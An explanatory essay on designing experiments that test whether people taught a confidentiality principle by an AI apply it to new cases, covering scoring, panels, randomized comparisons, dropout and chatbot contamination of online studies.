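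If the simulated learner does well, even high scores from real learners cannot show that they learned a principle. The examiner doesn't know exactly how Malik compares cases, so she should try several versions of the simulated learner, for example one that uses only the closest training case and another that replaces the readers' ratings with text scores. Real learners have to score higher than the most successful version.

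After the test, she can also check whether a learner's mistakes fall on the same cases as the simulated learner's. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* fitted models of this kind to each participant's answers, estimating a sensitivity and eight attention weights per person. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to estimate nine numbers reliably, so it is safer to fix the weights in advance from the readers' ratings.

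### When resemblance distracts someone who knows the principle

Cases that mislead Malik may also mislead Petra. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* argues that people who have a perfect rule may still be influenced by how much a new item looks like an old one, as when a bat looks like a bird. Petra might know the principle but read about another stubborn nursery worker and answer "report him" before thinking about the certificate. If every test case were like this, her low score would partly measure how easily she is distracted.

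The word task had the same problem. Herzog and Goldwater tested people on four lookalikes such as "lonsint" and four words with unfamiliar stems, and classified someone as a rule learner only if they got at least seven of the eight right. A person who knew the rule but was misled by two of the lookalikes would have counted as an exemplar learner.

Separate scores would have revealed such people, and the examiner can use them too. Besides the misleading cases, she needs cases where resemblance points to the right verdict and neutral cases that readers find equally similar to the "disclose" and "keep" cases. Malik should do well only where resemblance helps him, and little better than chance on the neutral cases. If Petra is distractible, she should do well on the neutral cases too and make mistakes only on the misleading ones.

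The misleading cases should also point in both directions, or learners may start to suspect every stubborn patient. Suppose a cheerful patient with whooping cough plans to attend his sister's birthday dinner, and her newborn baby will be there. He laughs off the doctor's advice to stay away, and only a call to the sister would protect the baby. A learner relying on remembered verdicts would favour silence here, but the principle requires disclosure. Sofia would also disclose, so this case separates her from Malik, unlike the case of the nursery worker with whooping cough.

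### Cases that learners have met elsewhere

Learners may already know a test case that the lesson didn't cover. In one Californian case, a student told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did so. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists may have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Psychology students often study this case, so if a test case retold it, they might just recall the ruling. The examiner should leave out famous dilemmas and, after the last case, ask learners whether any story reminded them of something they had read or studied. Asking earlier might prompt them to search their memories. Prior knowledge would also raise the scores of people who never had the lesson, so when the two groups are compared, it is more likely to hide an effect of the lesson than to create one.

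The lesson can also expose a learner to a test case, because a conversation with an AI has no fixed contents. A learner who is discussing the nursery worker may ask, "What if he were a cook?" The AI might reply that the doctor should warn the kitchen unless she can keep him out of it some other way. For that learner, the cook with typhoid is no longer a new case. The readers' ratings do not reflect this, because the readers compared the test with the twelve planned cases and not with what the AI said.

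The examiner therefore has to save and search every transcript. She can begin by searching for words from the test stories, such as "canteen", "lift" and "well", then use text-similarity software to compare each of the AI's messages with each test case. Someone who doesn't know the learners' scores should read the passages this finds and decide whether the AI gave a verdict on the same situation. If it did, the examiner can add that verdict to the memory of that person's simulated learner and check whether the simulation now predicts the right answer.

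She should decide before the test what to do with affected answers. Dropping them is simple, but learners who ask "what if" may be the ones who think hardest, and dropping their answers could make the lesson look less effective than it was. Reporting results with and without those answers would show how much the decision matters.

The examiner can only partly prevent the AI from discussing the test cases during the lesson. She can tell it to keep to the twelve cases, but she shouldn't list the test cases among the topics to avoid, because the AI might then mention them. Trattner also considers scripted assistants and fixed, prewritten answers. Either would give everyone the same lesson, but learners could no longer ask about their own cases.

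## Scoring answers without an agreed moral answer key

In the lung-scan study, hospital records showed which answers were right. An examiner who marks verdicts about confidences has no such records, so she needs to ask separately whether the learner applied what the AI taught and whether the learner now judges these cases better than before.

A fidelity score helps answer only the first question. Suppose another AI teaches people to break a confidence whenever an employer would want to know the secret. A learner who accepts this principle will tell the canteen that its cook has typhoid, but will also tell it when he has a mild stomach bug. She may score 100%, because learners can apply a bad principle to new cases as well as a good one. The examiner can add other scores, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

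| Score | What a high score suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: how often verdicts match the principle | The learner can apply the principle | Whether the principle is any good |
| Consistency: how often matched cases with the same structural features get the same verdict | The learner treats like cases alike | Whether the verdicts are right. Oskar, who never reveals a secret, scores 100% |
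| Sensitivity and indifference: how often the verdict changes when an edit changes a deciding fact, and stays the same when it changes only the surface | The learner responds to the right facts | Whether the verdict changes in the right direction |
| Reasons, which blind raters mark against a rubric | The learner can name the relevant facts | Whether those facts led to the verdict |
| Agreement with a panel | The learner judges as other thoughtful people do | Whether the panel is right |

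### When most cases call for silence

Even the fidelity score can mislead, because only 6 of the 24 test cases call for disclosure, so Oskar scores 75% by keeping quiet in all 24. A balanced score removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the "disclose" and "keep" cases.

| Learner | "Disclose" cases (6) | "Keep" cases (18) | Plain score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra, who applies the principle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
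| Sofia, who discloses if the harm is serious | 100% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Oskar, who never discloses | 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Someone who always discloses | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Someone who knows the principle but slips on one case in six | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Oskar's score falls to 50%, the average for tossing a coin. But Sofia's rises from 75% to 83%, although she has learned nothing new. Her six mistakes are all among the "keep" cases, which now make up half of the score, and she loses a third of that half. Her score now looks no worse than that of someone who knows the principle but is a little careless.

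The cell scores distinguish Sofia from the careless learner. All of Sofia's mistakes are in one cell, while the careless learner gets about five out of six right in every cell. If the careless learner's slips are independent, the chance of getting all six wrong in a particular cell is about 1 in 47,000. So the balanced score is a useful summary only if the examiner prints the four cell scores next to it.

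### Philosophers and the order of cases

Consistency is an attractive standard because the examiner can measure it without knowing which verdicts are right. But even specialists are less consistent than one might expect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which hypothetical cases were presented affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

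In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one case, someone flips a switch to send the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into its path or pulls a lever that drops a person there. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it.

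Of the people who saw the switch case first, 24% gave it the same rating as the push case, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. For the switch and the drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, and neither the delay nor a self-reported stable opinion detectably reduced the effect. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics rated the two cases alike 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, but this comparison included only 99 of them, so their especially large shift may be chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers too.

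Wording had an even larger effect. In another scenario, participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. The gamble was chosen by 32% of the philosophers when the text said how many people would "be saved", and by 79% when it described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that some of these shifts might be rational, for example if readers take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200.

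An examiner therefore can't require perfect consistency from Petra, since many ethics specialists would fail, or treat more consistency as better judgment. The people who saw the push or the drop first gave more matching ratings, but apparently because they carried their first rating over to the switch. Similarly, a learner who has just advised the nurse to report the cook may give that advice again when the canteen accepts sick notes, to avoid contradicting herself. Besides shuffling the cases, the examiner should find out how much order and wording affect people who haven't had the lesson. Nobody had taught the participants a rule for the boxcar cases just beforehand. A clear rule might make verdicts steadier, and the examiner could measure whether it does.

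### Asking two questions about each case

Oskar's silence may mean that he did not understand the principle, or that he understands it but thinks it wrong, perhaps because patients who fear exposure will stop coming to the clinic. The examiner cannot tell which from his verdicts alone, and so should ask both "What do you think the nurse should do?" and "What does the AI's principle imply here?"

| | The learner's own verdict matches the principle | The learner's own verdict differs |
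|---|---|---|
| Says correctly what the principle implies | Understands it, and may accept it | Understands it and rejects it, at least here |
| Gets the implication wrong | Reached the verdict in some other way | Has not learned the principle, or has forgotten it |

If Oskar correctly says what the principle implies in all 24 cases, the AI has taught him its principle without persuading him of it. An experimenter could call this a success if the goal was to teach the principle, but not if it was to change what people do. On Hills's account, Oskar would still lack moral understanding, because he doesn't believe that the nurse should speak.

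Learners should give their own verdicts on all the cases before they are asked about the principle, because that question would remind them of it, like the hint in the radiation experiments. The instructions should also say that there is no penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Any prizes for accuracy should depend only on the second question.

A disadvantage of this order is that people may adjust a principle to fit verdicts they have already given. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked their participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means of saving others is worse than causing one as a side effect. The doctrine does not distinguish between pushing a person and dropping one, since both use the death as a means. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers endorsed it after seeing the push case, and only 50% after seeing the drop case. Those who saw the push case may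 have endorsed the doctrine because it seemed to justify their strong dislike of pushing.

In the 2012 study, philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine was 46% or 62%, depending on the order of the cases, but the later study found no such effect (59% and 62%). Even so, a learner who has just advised disclosure might remember the AI's principle as more permissive than it was. To check for this, the examiner could ask some learners what the principle implies in stories they haven't yet judged.

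### Marking the reasons

The reasons given for a verdict can show what the verdict alone does not, and raters can score them without agreeing on the verdict. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI models, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion covers one thing a good answer should include or avoid and has a weight from −3 to +3. A rubric for the cook's case might give three points for considering whether anything short of disclosure would protect the customers, give two for saying how serious the harm is, and subtract two for treating his stubbornness as a reason to expose him.

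Two experts independently checked whether AI answers met such criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In another check, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, and an AI judge gave the two sets average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. So a rubric can apparently reward good reasoning for either conclusion, although 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias.

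Part of *MOREBENCH* resembles the question about what the principle implies. Models had to reason within a named moral theory, such as Kant's, and the experts wrote criteria for reasoning solely in line with that theory. A model could reason well within the theory even if it would otherwise reach a different conclusion, just as Oskar could explain a principle he rejects.

Longer answers tended to score higher because they had more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also calculated a score adjusted for length. Length would matter when testing people taught by an AI, because they may have picked up its habit of listing every consideration. A word limit would help with this. The raters should not know who had the lesson, and the examiner can remove the verdict from each answer before the raters read it.

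These precautions don't ensure that the reasons produced the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six well-known dilemmas from 13 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI judge sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. The judge placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with a typical figure of about 20% for people. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted lower stages better. That last finding is questionable, because people at several stages can defend the same choice. But the study does show that AI explanations of moral choices tend to sound very principled, whatever the dilemma, so a learner could pick up the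 style without learning to apply the principles.

### The Defining Issues Test

Psychologists who study moral reasoning have long worried about relying on people's explanations of their judgments. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, point out that people in Kohlberg's interviews talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while people in the psychologist Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists of a particular school. They suggest that people who have to explain their judgments may repeat what they think psychologists are saying. Someone who has just been taught by an AI might similarly repeat what the AI said.

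The Defining Issues Test asks people to recognise important considerations instead of producing them. Each dilemma comes with 12 short items, and people rate how important each one is and then rank the top four. For the nurse and the cook, invented items might be "Would the cook be angry with her?", "Do the clinic's rules allow it?" and "Could a rule about secrets be fair to both patients and customers?" These represent the test's three types of thinking, which concern personal interests, existing norms, and, in the type called postconventional, the principles that norms should satisfy.

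The traditional score, P, is the percentage of ranking points that go to postconventional items. First place earns four points, second three, third two and fourth one. Someone who puts postconventional items first and third on a dilemma gives them six of its ten points, or 60%. A newer index, N2, also takes into account how firmly people reject the simpler items.

Considerable evidence suggests that the test measures something related to education. In the sample that Rest and colleagues used to compare two versions of the test, the average P score was 23 among ninth-graders and 54 among graduate and professional students. Rest and colleagues also cite a review of more than 50 teaching studies, in which classes that discussed dilemmas gained 0.41 standard deviations and comparison groups gained 0.09. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development still offers the test, with norms updated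 in 2023 (*About the DIT*).

The test is much less useful for finding out what Ines or Petra learned, because the score ignores their verdicts. It also treats postconventional thinking as more advanced, so a higher score counts as improvement only for someone who accepts that view of moral development. Rest and colleagues think their approach is more informative about laws and institutions than about personal relationships, and the case of a neighbour's secret mainly concerns personal relationships.

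The score may also depend on a feel for sophisticated language. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that highly gifted adolescents outscored college freshmen four to five years older. Rest and colleagues answer that scores predict education, political views and other outcomes even after allowing for verbal ability and general intelligence. To catch people who choose items for their lofty wording, they also include some grand but meaningless items and discard the answers of anyone who ranks too many of them highly.

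This check would not catch a learner who chooses meaningful items because they sound like the AI. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had a postconventional score typical of graduate students, although the models they tested were inconsistent across dilemmas. A person who spent an evening talking with such a model might get better at recognising the items it would rank highly, and so score higher without judging any new case differently. None of these studies tested whether this happens, but the possibility is a good reason not to use a higher score as the main evidence of transfer.

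### Process dissociation

Process dissociation is closer to the examiner's method because it compares matched versions of a story. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used it to separate the tendency to reject acts that cause harm from the tendency to choose whatever has the best overall outcome. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* explains that an ordinary dilemma cannot separate them because a choice for one automatically counts as a choice against the other.

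In one of their dilemmas, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. The two tendencies conflict here, so the case is incongruent. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old lady was, and both tendencies favour not swerving. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, set out the model. Concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, aversion to harm decides with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harmful act. The chance of rejecting the act is therefore

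congruent: *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

incongruent: (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) then gives *D*.

Suppose two people each reject the harmful act in four of ten incongruent dilemmas. An ordinary test would give them the same score. But the first rejects it in nine of ten congruent dilemmas, so *U* = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *D* = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The second rejects it in only five, so *U* = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and *D* = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44. The second person is much less responsive to outcomes and less averse to harm. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a demanding mental task while they judged the dilemmas lowered only *U*, while encouraging empathy raised only *D*, which supports treating *U* and *D* as separate.

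The meaning of the numbers is less certain. *D* seems to reflect an emotional aversion to harmful acts, but Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that it can also reflect deliberate use of moral rules. *Social class and moral judgment* warns that a pattern of answers can be consistent with an abstract principle without reflecting it. A later method, the CNI model, also measures people's willingness to act regardless of norms and consequences. However, one of its users commented on Minds Online that it has too few dilemmas to score individuals.

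Neither number measures fidelity to the confidentiality principle, but the examiner can use the same reasoning. She could write two versions of stories that resemble training cases where the AI advised disclosure. In the first, the principle also supports disclosure. In the second it doesn't, because a gentler remedy exists. Let *R* be the chance that the learner decides by the principle, and *M* the chance that the learner decides by resemblance when not using the principle. A learner who discloses in 90% of the first versions and 30% of the second has *R* = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and *M* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

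For Malik, *R* is 0 and *M* is 1, as expected. But Sofia gets the same values, because the harm is serious in both kinds of case and she discloses every time. An examiner using only the formula would mistake her shortcut for memory, so the results for the other cells would still be needed.

### A panel that disagrees

To test whether someone's judgment has improved, the examiner needs a standard other than the AI's principle. One option is a panel of people with different moral outlooks who haven't seen the principle. They judge what the nurse should do, unlike the earlier raters, who judged what the principle implies.

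Suppose 19 of 20 panel members would report the cook with typhoid when nothing else would keep him out of the kitchen, but they split 11 to 9 in favour of silence about the coffee thief. An examiner who used the majority verdict as the answer key would mark a learner wrong for reporting the thief. If she reports the split, readers can see that nearly half the panel agrees with the learner. She can also score each verdict by the share of the panel that gave it. The highest possible average across the two cases would then be 75%, for a learner who sided with the majority on both, so she should report that maximum as well.

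Researchers should compare the panel's verdicts with what learners think, not with what learners say the principle implies. If a lesson raises fidelity but lowers agreement with the panel, the AI has probably persuaded people of something that most of the panel rejects. The panel could still be wrong, however. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, so a panel of them would have marked down a learner who favoured honesty.

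The order of the cases is also likely to affect panel members, even ethicists, so each member should see them in a different order. Where the panel remains evenly split, a change in a learner's verdict in either direction is not evidence of improvement. The examiner can still check whether the learner now notices a relevant fact that she missed before, such as the canteen's policy on sick notes.

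## Running the comparison with the AI withdrawn

If Ines scores 84% on new cases ten days after her evening with the AI, she may have learned a lot from it, or she may already have been capable of that score. To find out what the lesson changed, an experimenter has to compare people who had it with people who spent the time differently, and test all of them without the AI. Trattner's protocol of September 2026 describes such a trial for AI fact-checking tools. Applying it to moral judgement is an adaptation, because the scores below measure how faithfully people apply the AI's principle, not whether their verdicts are correct.

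### Three groups and two sessions

In the first session, every learner judges some new cases without AI, which gives the examiner a baseline. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of three groups. The first group discusses the twelve clinic cases with the AI, which gives its verdict and reasons. The second practises on the same cases without AI. The third spends the same amount of time on an unrelated task, such as a geography quiz.

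The practice group needs more help than it would in a fact-checking trial. People can find out for themselves which claims are true by checking the evidence, but they can't work out the AI's principle just by thinking about a case, such as a patient with tuberculosis. If the practice group never heard the principle, the AI group could do better simply because it had been told. The examiner should therefore give the practice group the principle on paper, let them judge each case, and then show them the verdict and reasons the AI would have given. Any difference between the two groups would then reflect the whole arrangement, including who judged first and who could ask questions, so it would not show which part mattered.

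About ten days later, all three groups judge new cases without the AI. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, with later tests to support any claim that the effect lasts for months. The main score has to come from people's own verdicts, because the group without a lesson never heard the principle and can't say what it implies. After the last test, the examiner tells everyone that the AI was instructed to follow a single principle, and explains the main objections to that principle.

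### The transfer effect and the tool-removal cost

Trattner calls the transfer effect the Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE. In a shortened form, its formula is

ETE(*c*, *k*) = average of [*Y*(*c*) − *Y*(*k*)]

Here *c* is the AI lesson, *k* is the comparison activity, and *Y* is the score a person would later get on new cases after one or the other. The average covers the people and cases the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about. Trattner's full formula also specifies the delay, the distance of the cases, the other help people may use and any tests in between, since changing any of these could change the result. Nobody can take part in both groups, so the examiner never sees both scores for the same person. Instead, she subtracts one group's average from the other's, which is fair because people were assigned to the groups at random.

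The tool-removal cost, or TRC, keeps the lesson the same and changes only whether the AI is available now:

TRC(*c*) = average of [*Y*(*c*, with the AI) − *Y*(*c*, without the AI)]

To measure the tool-removal cost, the examiner gives the AI group some extra new cases straight after the lesson and randomly decides for each case whether the AI is available. With a fixed order, tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of removing the AI. In Trattner's study of health claims, two groups practised with an AI and then judged eight new claims, always the first four with the AI and the last four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, so Trattner does not treat these drops as tool-removal costs.

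A learner may have gained a great deal from the AI and still do better with it beside her, so a tool-removal cost doesn't show that she has lost a skill. The figure is also harder to interpret in a moral trial. If the AI applies its own principle reliably, any learner can get a near-perfect fidelity score by copying it, so the figure may mostly reflect how willing people are to copy. Measuring it also requires extra cases, which give the AI group a longer lesson. Trattner suggests giving these cases to only a random subset of each group, or leaving them out of a small study.

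### Reading an invented result

Suppose 200 people in each group take the final test, with these balanced scores:

| | AI lesson | Practice without AI | No lesson | Transfer effect against practice | Transfer effect against no lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cases | 84 | 82 | 66 | +2 | +18 |
| Far cases | 64 | 74 | 62 | −10 | +2 |

On near cases, the +18 over the no-lesson group is good evidence that the AI lesson brought people's verdicts closer to the principle, but the +2 over the practice group suggests that practice would have done about as much. An experimenter who compared the AI group only with the practice group might conclude that the AI taught people nothing, when both groups had learned. If she compared it only with the no-lesson group, she might recommend the AI without realising that practice on paper works about as well.

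The tool-removal cost shows whether the AI was useful while people had it. If the AI group scored 95 with the AI just after the lesson and 80 without it, the AI clearly was. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan" when the group's later scores are equivalent to those of the comparison group. In this example, the term fits the comparison with practice, but the AI group did have a lasting gain over people who had no lesson.

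On far cases, such as the story about the archivist, the +2 suggests that little of the benefit carried over. The −10 suggests that people would have been better prepared for these cases if they had practised alone.

Even the −10 doesn't show that the AI damaged anyone's judgement. If the AI group scored 60 on far cases at baseline, it has improved by four points and still trails the practice group by ten. If it scored 70, it has fallen by six, but the other groups may have fallen too, perhaps because people took less care in the second session. To show a loss of skill, the examiner would need to find that the AI group's scores fell further from baseline than the no-lesson group's, on tests of equal difficulty. Nothing in the table suggests this, since the AI group finished slightly ahead of the no-lesson group.

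The AI group's score drops by 20 points between near and far cases, compared with 8 points for practice and 4 for no lesson. So the far cases are a little harder for everyone, but much harder for the AI group. The obvious explanation is that many of its members judge by resemblance to the clinic cases, as Malik does. But they may also know the principle and not think of it when they read about an archive, or they may have concluded that it applies only to doctors, since the AI discussed only patients. Or the far stories may happen to contain something that this group in particular finds difficult. Comparing their mistakes with the simulated learner's would help to show whether resemblance is the reason.

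### Rotating the cases

A comparison with baseline makes sense only if the two tests are equally hard, and an author can't guarantee that by reading them through. Trattner recommends writing matched lists of cases and rotating them:

| Learners | Baseline | Extra cases after the lesson | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | List A | List B | List C |
| One third | List B | List C | List A |
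| One third | List C | List A | List B |

Every list now appears equally often at every stage, so an easy list can't make people seem to improve. No one sees the same case twice either. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same 20 dilemmas before, during and two weeks after a discussion with an AI, which leaves open whether people judged afresh or remembered their earlier answers. Rotation requires more writing, because three lists of six add up to eighteen stories, six at each distance.

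Adding stories also reduces the uncertainty caused by differences between stories, which adding people cannot do. Suppose the AI group's disadvantage against practice has a standard deviation of 10 points across far stories, and people's far scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The second figure is plausible because each person judges only two far "disclose" cases and loses 25 points for a mistake on one of them. The table shows roughly how precise the estimate of −10 would be.

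| People per group | Far stories | 95% interval for the transfer effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | −24 to +4 |
| 400 | 2 | −24 to +4 |
| 200 | 6 | −19 to −1 |

Doubling the number of people hardly helps, because it makes the result more precise only for the same two stories. Tripling the number of stories rules out zero, even though each learner still judges only two far stories. According to *Power contours* (2019), the items limit the chance of detecting a real effect in such designs, even with unlimited participants. Simulations in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024), a paper on online studies of speech production, support this. In one, a study with 20 items would have had less than a 60% chance of detecting the effect, even with 96 participants.

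The statistical model therefore has to treat people and cases as separate sources of variation. A simplified version of Trattner's predicts the log-odds that person *i*'s verdict on case *j* matches the principle:

log-odds = group + distance + (group × distance) + baseline score + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

The term *u*ᵢ is how well this person does in general, and *v*ⱼ is how easy this case is. The product of group and distance lets the AI group's performance fall further than the others' on far cases. Trattner adds that the lesson's effect may also vary between cases, which these terms don't cover. For the moral test, the model should let the lesson's effect vary between stories as well as cases, since four versions of one story are not independent. Analysts who ignore variation between items risk false alarms, and *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*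 (2019) cites work in which the false alarm rate climbed towards 100% as the number of participants grew.

### When two groups score about the same

With 200 people per group, neither +2 difference in the results table would be statistically significant, but this would not show that the groups were the same, because the study may simply have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those he checked relied on a non-significant result. To claim that two groups are practically the same, the experimenter must decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, and then show that the true difference probably lies within those bounds. The usual procedure requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fit inside them.

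The examiner might choose a margin of six points, which is less than a person would lose for a single mistake on a far "keep" case. If she considers only the variation between people, the interval for the +2 difference on far cases runs from about −1 to +5. This is within the margin, so she can say that the AI lesson was equivalent to no lesson for these particular stories. If she also allows for the variation between the six stories, the interval widens to about −5 to +9. This extends beyond the margin, so she can't say whether the two are equivalent for far cases in general.

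Narrower margins require more participants. Lakens calculates that a margin of 0.3 standard deviations requires 191 people per group, and a margin of 0.2 requires 429. With a standard deviation of 20 points, these are margins of six and four points. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, and they don't allow for variation between stories. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a later paper on why checking an AI's answers might help people learn, estimates that a two-point margin on an 18-claim test would require about 530 people per group.

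A study can also fail to show either a difference or equivalence. In Trattner's study of health claims, 474 of 552 people returned after about eight days. Those who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer did not differ significantly from those who had seen the answer first (*p* = .052), but the results were too imprecise to establish that the two groups were within five points of each other.

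### Learners who do not return

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. Practising alone is harder work than reading an AI's verdicts, so more people may drop out of the practice group. Suppose 30% of the practice group and 10% of the AI group never come back. The far scores of 74 and 64 then describe only those who returned. If the missing people would all have scored 62, like people with no lesson, the full groups would average 70.4 and 63.8, and the transfer effect would be −6.6 instead of −10.

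The examiner can't know what the missing people would have scored, but she can report how many people started and finished in each group, calculate the result under several assumptions and show how much it changes. Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Lyu and colleagues excluded the 34 of their 160 participants who missed a session, then two more people. This left groups of 60 and 64, which were similar in size but may no longer have been alike in other ways. The examiner can also plan for dropout by recruiting extra people. If 80% usually return, she can recruit 250 per group to end up with about 200.

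The examiner can create the same problem herself by removing people who do badly. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers excluded participants who could not solve basic fraction problems. Weak participants in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers, so more of them may have stayed in. The researchers acknowledged this and addressed it in a second experiment. In the moral trial, the examiner should exclude people only for what they did before random assignment.

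### When the AI is not really gone

A learner who takes the final test at home can ask another chatbot for help. If one in five people in the AI group did so and scored 90 on far cases instead of 64, the group's average would rise by five points, and the measured transfer effect compared with no lesson would grow from +2 to +7. People who have just spent an hour discussing such cases with an AI may also be the most likely to consult one again.

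How often participants use a chatbot anyway depends heavily on where they are recruited. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey on two platforms that pay people to take part in research (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. Nobody on Prolific admitted it. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on copied and pasted text to detect chatbot use. That would be little use here, because a learner can show a case to a chatbot on her phone and then click an answer such as "disclose".

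Asking people not to use AI might help. Xu and Malkin asked this of another 50 people on Prolific and suspected none of them of using it, down from 8%, but the groups were so small that the drop could be chance. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, cite a study in which up to 24% used a chatbot despite such a request. Researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worried that a warning may give people the idea of using AI.

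Another drawback of warnings in this trial is that "Please do not use AI" reminds only the AI group of its lesson just before the test. The examiner should instead put the rule in the consent form that everyone signs at the start. She can enforce it best by holding the final test in a supervised room without phones, or over a video call in which people give their verdicts aloud. A locked-down browser is cheaper but doesn't stop people from using a second device. She also needs to close the AI's chat window after the lesson, or learners may reread the conversation.

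The test page can also remind people of the AI in subtler ways. If it has the same colours and layout as the lesson, or lists considerations under bold headings as the AI did, people may think of the principle when they otherwise wouldn't. An invitation that says "Welcome back to our study of AI and secrets" might have the same effect. A plain page, a neutral invitation and cases written in an ordinary person's prose reduce this risk. To measure any remaining effect, the examiner could show a random half of each group the lesson's layout and compare the two halves' scores.

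Testing too early also fails to withdraw the AI fully, because its words are still fresh in learners' minds. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) asked people follow-up questions right after they had worked with an AI, and some of the benefit carried over. The paper describes this as short-run performance, not lasting skill. But an immediate test can also understate an effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 people, the shift in moral judgements was larger two weeks after the conversation than straight after it. An examiner who wants to know how the effect changes over time should give the early test to a random half of the learners, because taking it may affect their results on the later one.

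### Testing without a reminder, then with one

The AI group may have needed a hint on the far cases, as many students did in the radiation experiments, and a second round can test this. Once everyone has finished, the examiner shows the far cases again and tells a random half of the AI and practice groups that the cases they worked on in the first session may be relevant. She doesn't repeat the principle, since that would teach it again. She only invites the other half, and everyone in the no-lesson group, to reconsider their answers, which shows how much people gain from a second look.

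Suppose the AI group's far score rises to 79 with the reminder and to 66 without it, while the practice group reaches 80 and 76. Most of the AI group's difficulty would then have been in thinking of the principle, and the examiner should not say its members only remember verdicts. The unprompted score of 64 is still the better guide to what they would do on their own.

If the score stays near 66 even with the reminder, failing to think of the lesson can't be the main explanation. Some learners may believe that the principle doesn't cover archives, and the examiner can check this by asking them what it implies for archives. Others may have learned something different from the lesson, and their wrong answers are the best evidence of what they learned.

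## Detecting a shortcut copied from the AI

Sofia came up with her shortcut herself. The AI applied both conditions to every clinic case, but she noticed only how serious the harm was. An AI can also have a shortcut and pass it on. Suppose an AI states the confidentiality principle correctly but in practice recommends disclosure whenever children are in serious danger, even if a gentler step would protect them. Nadia, another hypothetical learner, picks up this habit and, in the test, advises the archivist to warn the school about the lead, even though the county would test the well on request.

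An examiner could easily mistake this for successful learning, because Nadia applies a rule to new cases without help and may still do so weeks later. If the examiner used the AI's verdicts as the answer key, Nadia would get full marks for the archive story. If the key were based on the written principle, she would get the story wrong, but her total score would not show that her mistake came from the AI.

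### An AI that mislabelled one kind of sample

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) were the first to show experimentally that people keep making an AI's systematic error after they stop using it. Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. The researchers told them to go by the more common colour. A dark majority meant disease for half the participants, and a light majority did for the rest. Everyone practised the rule first.

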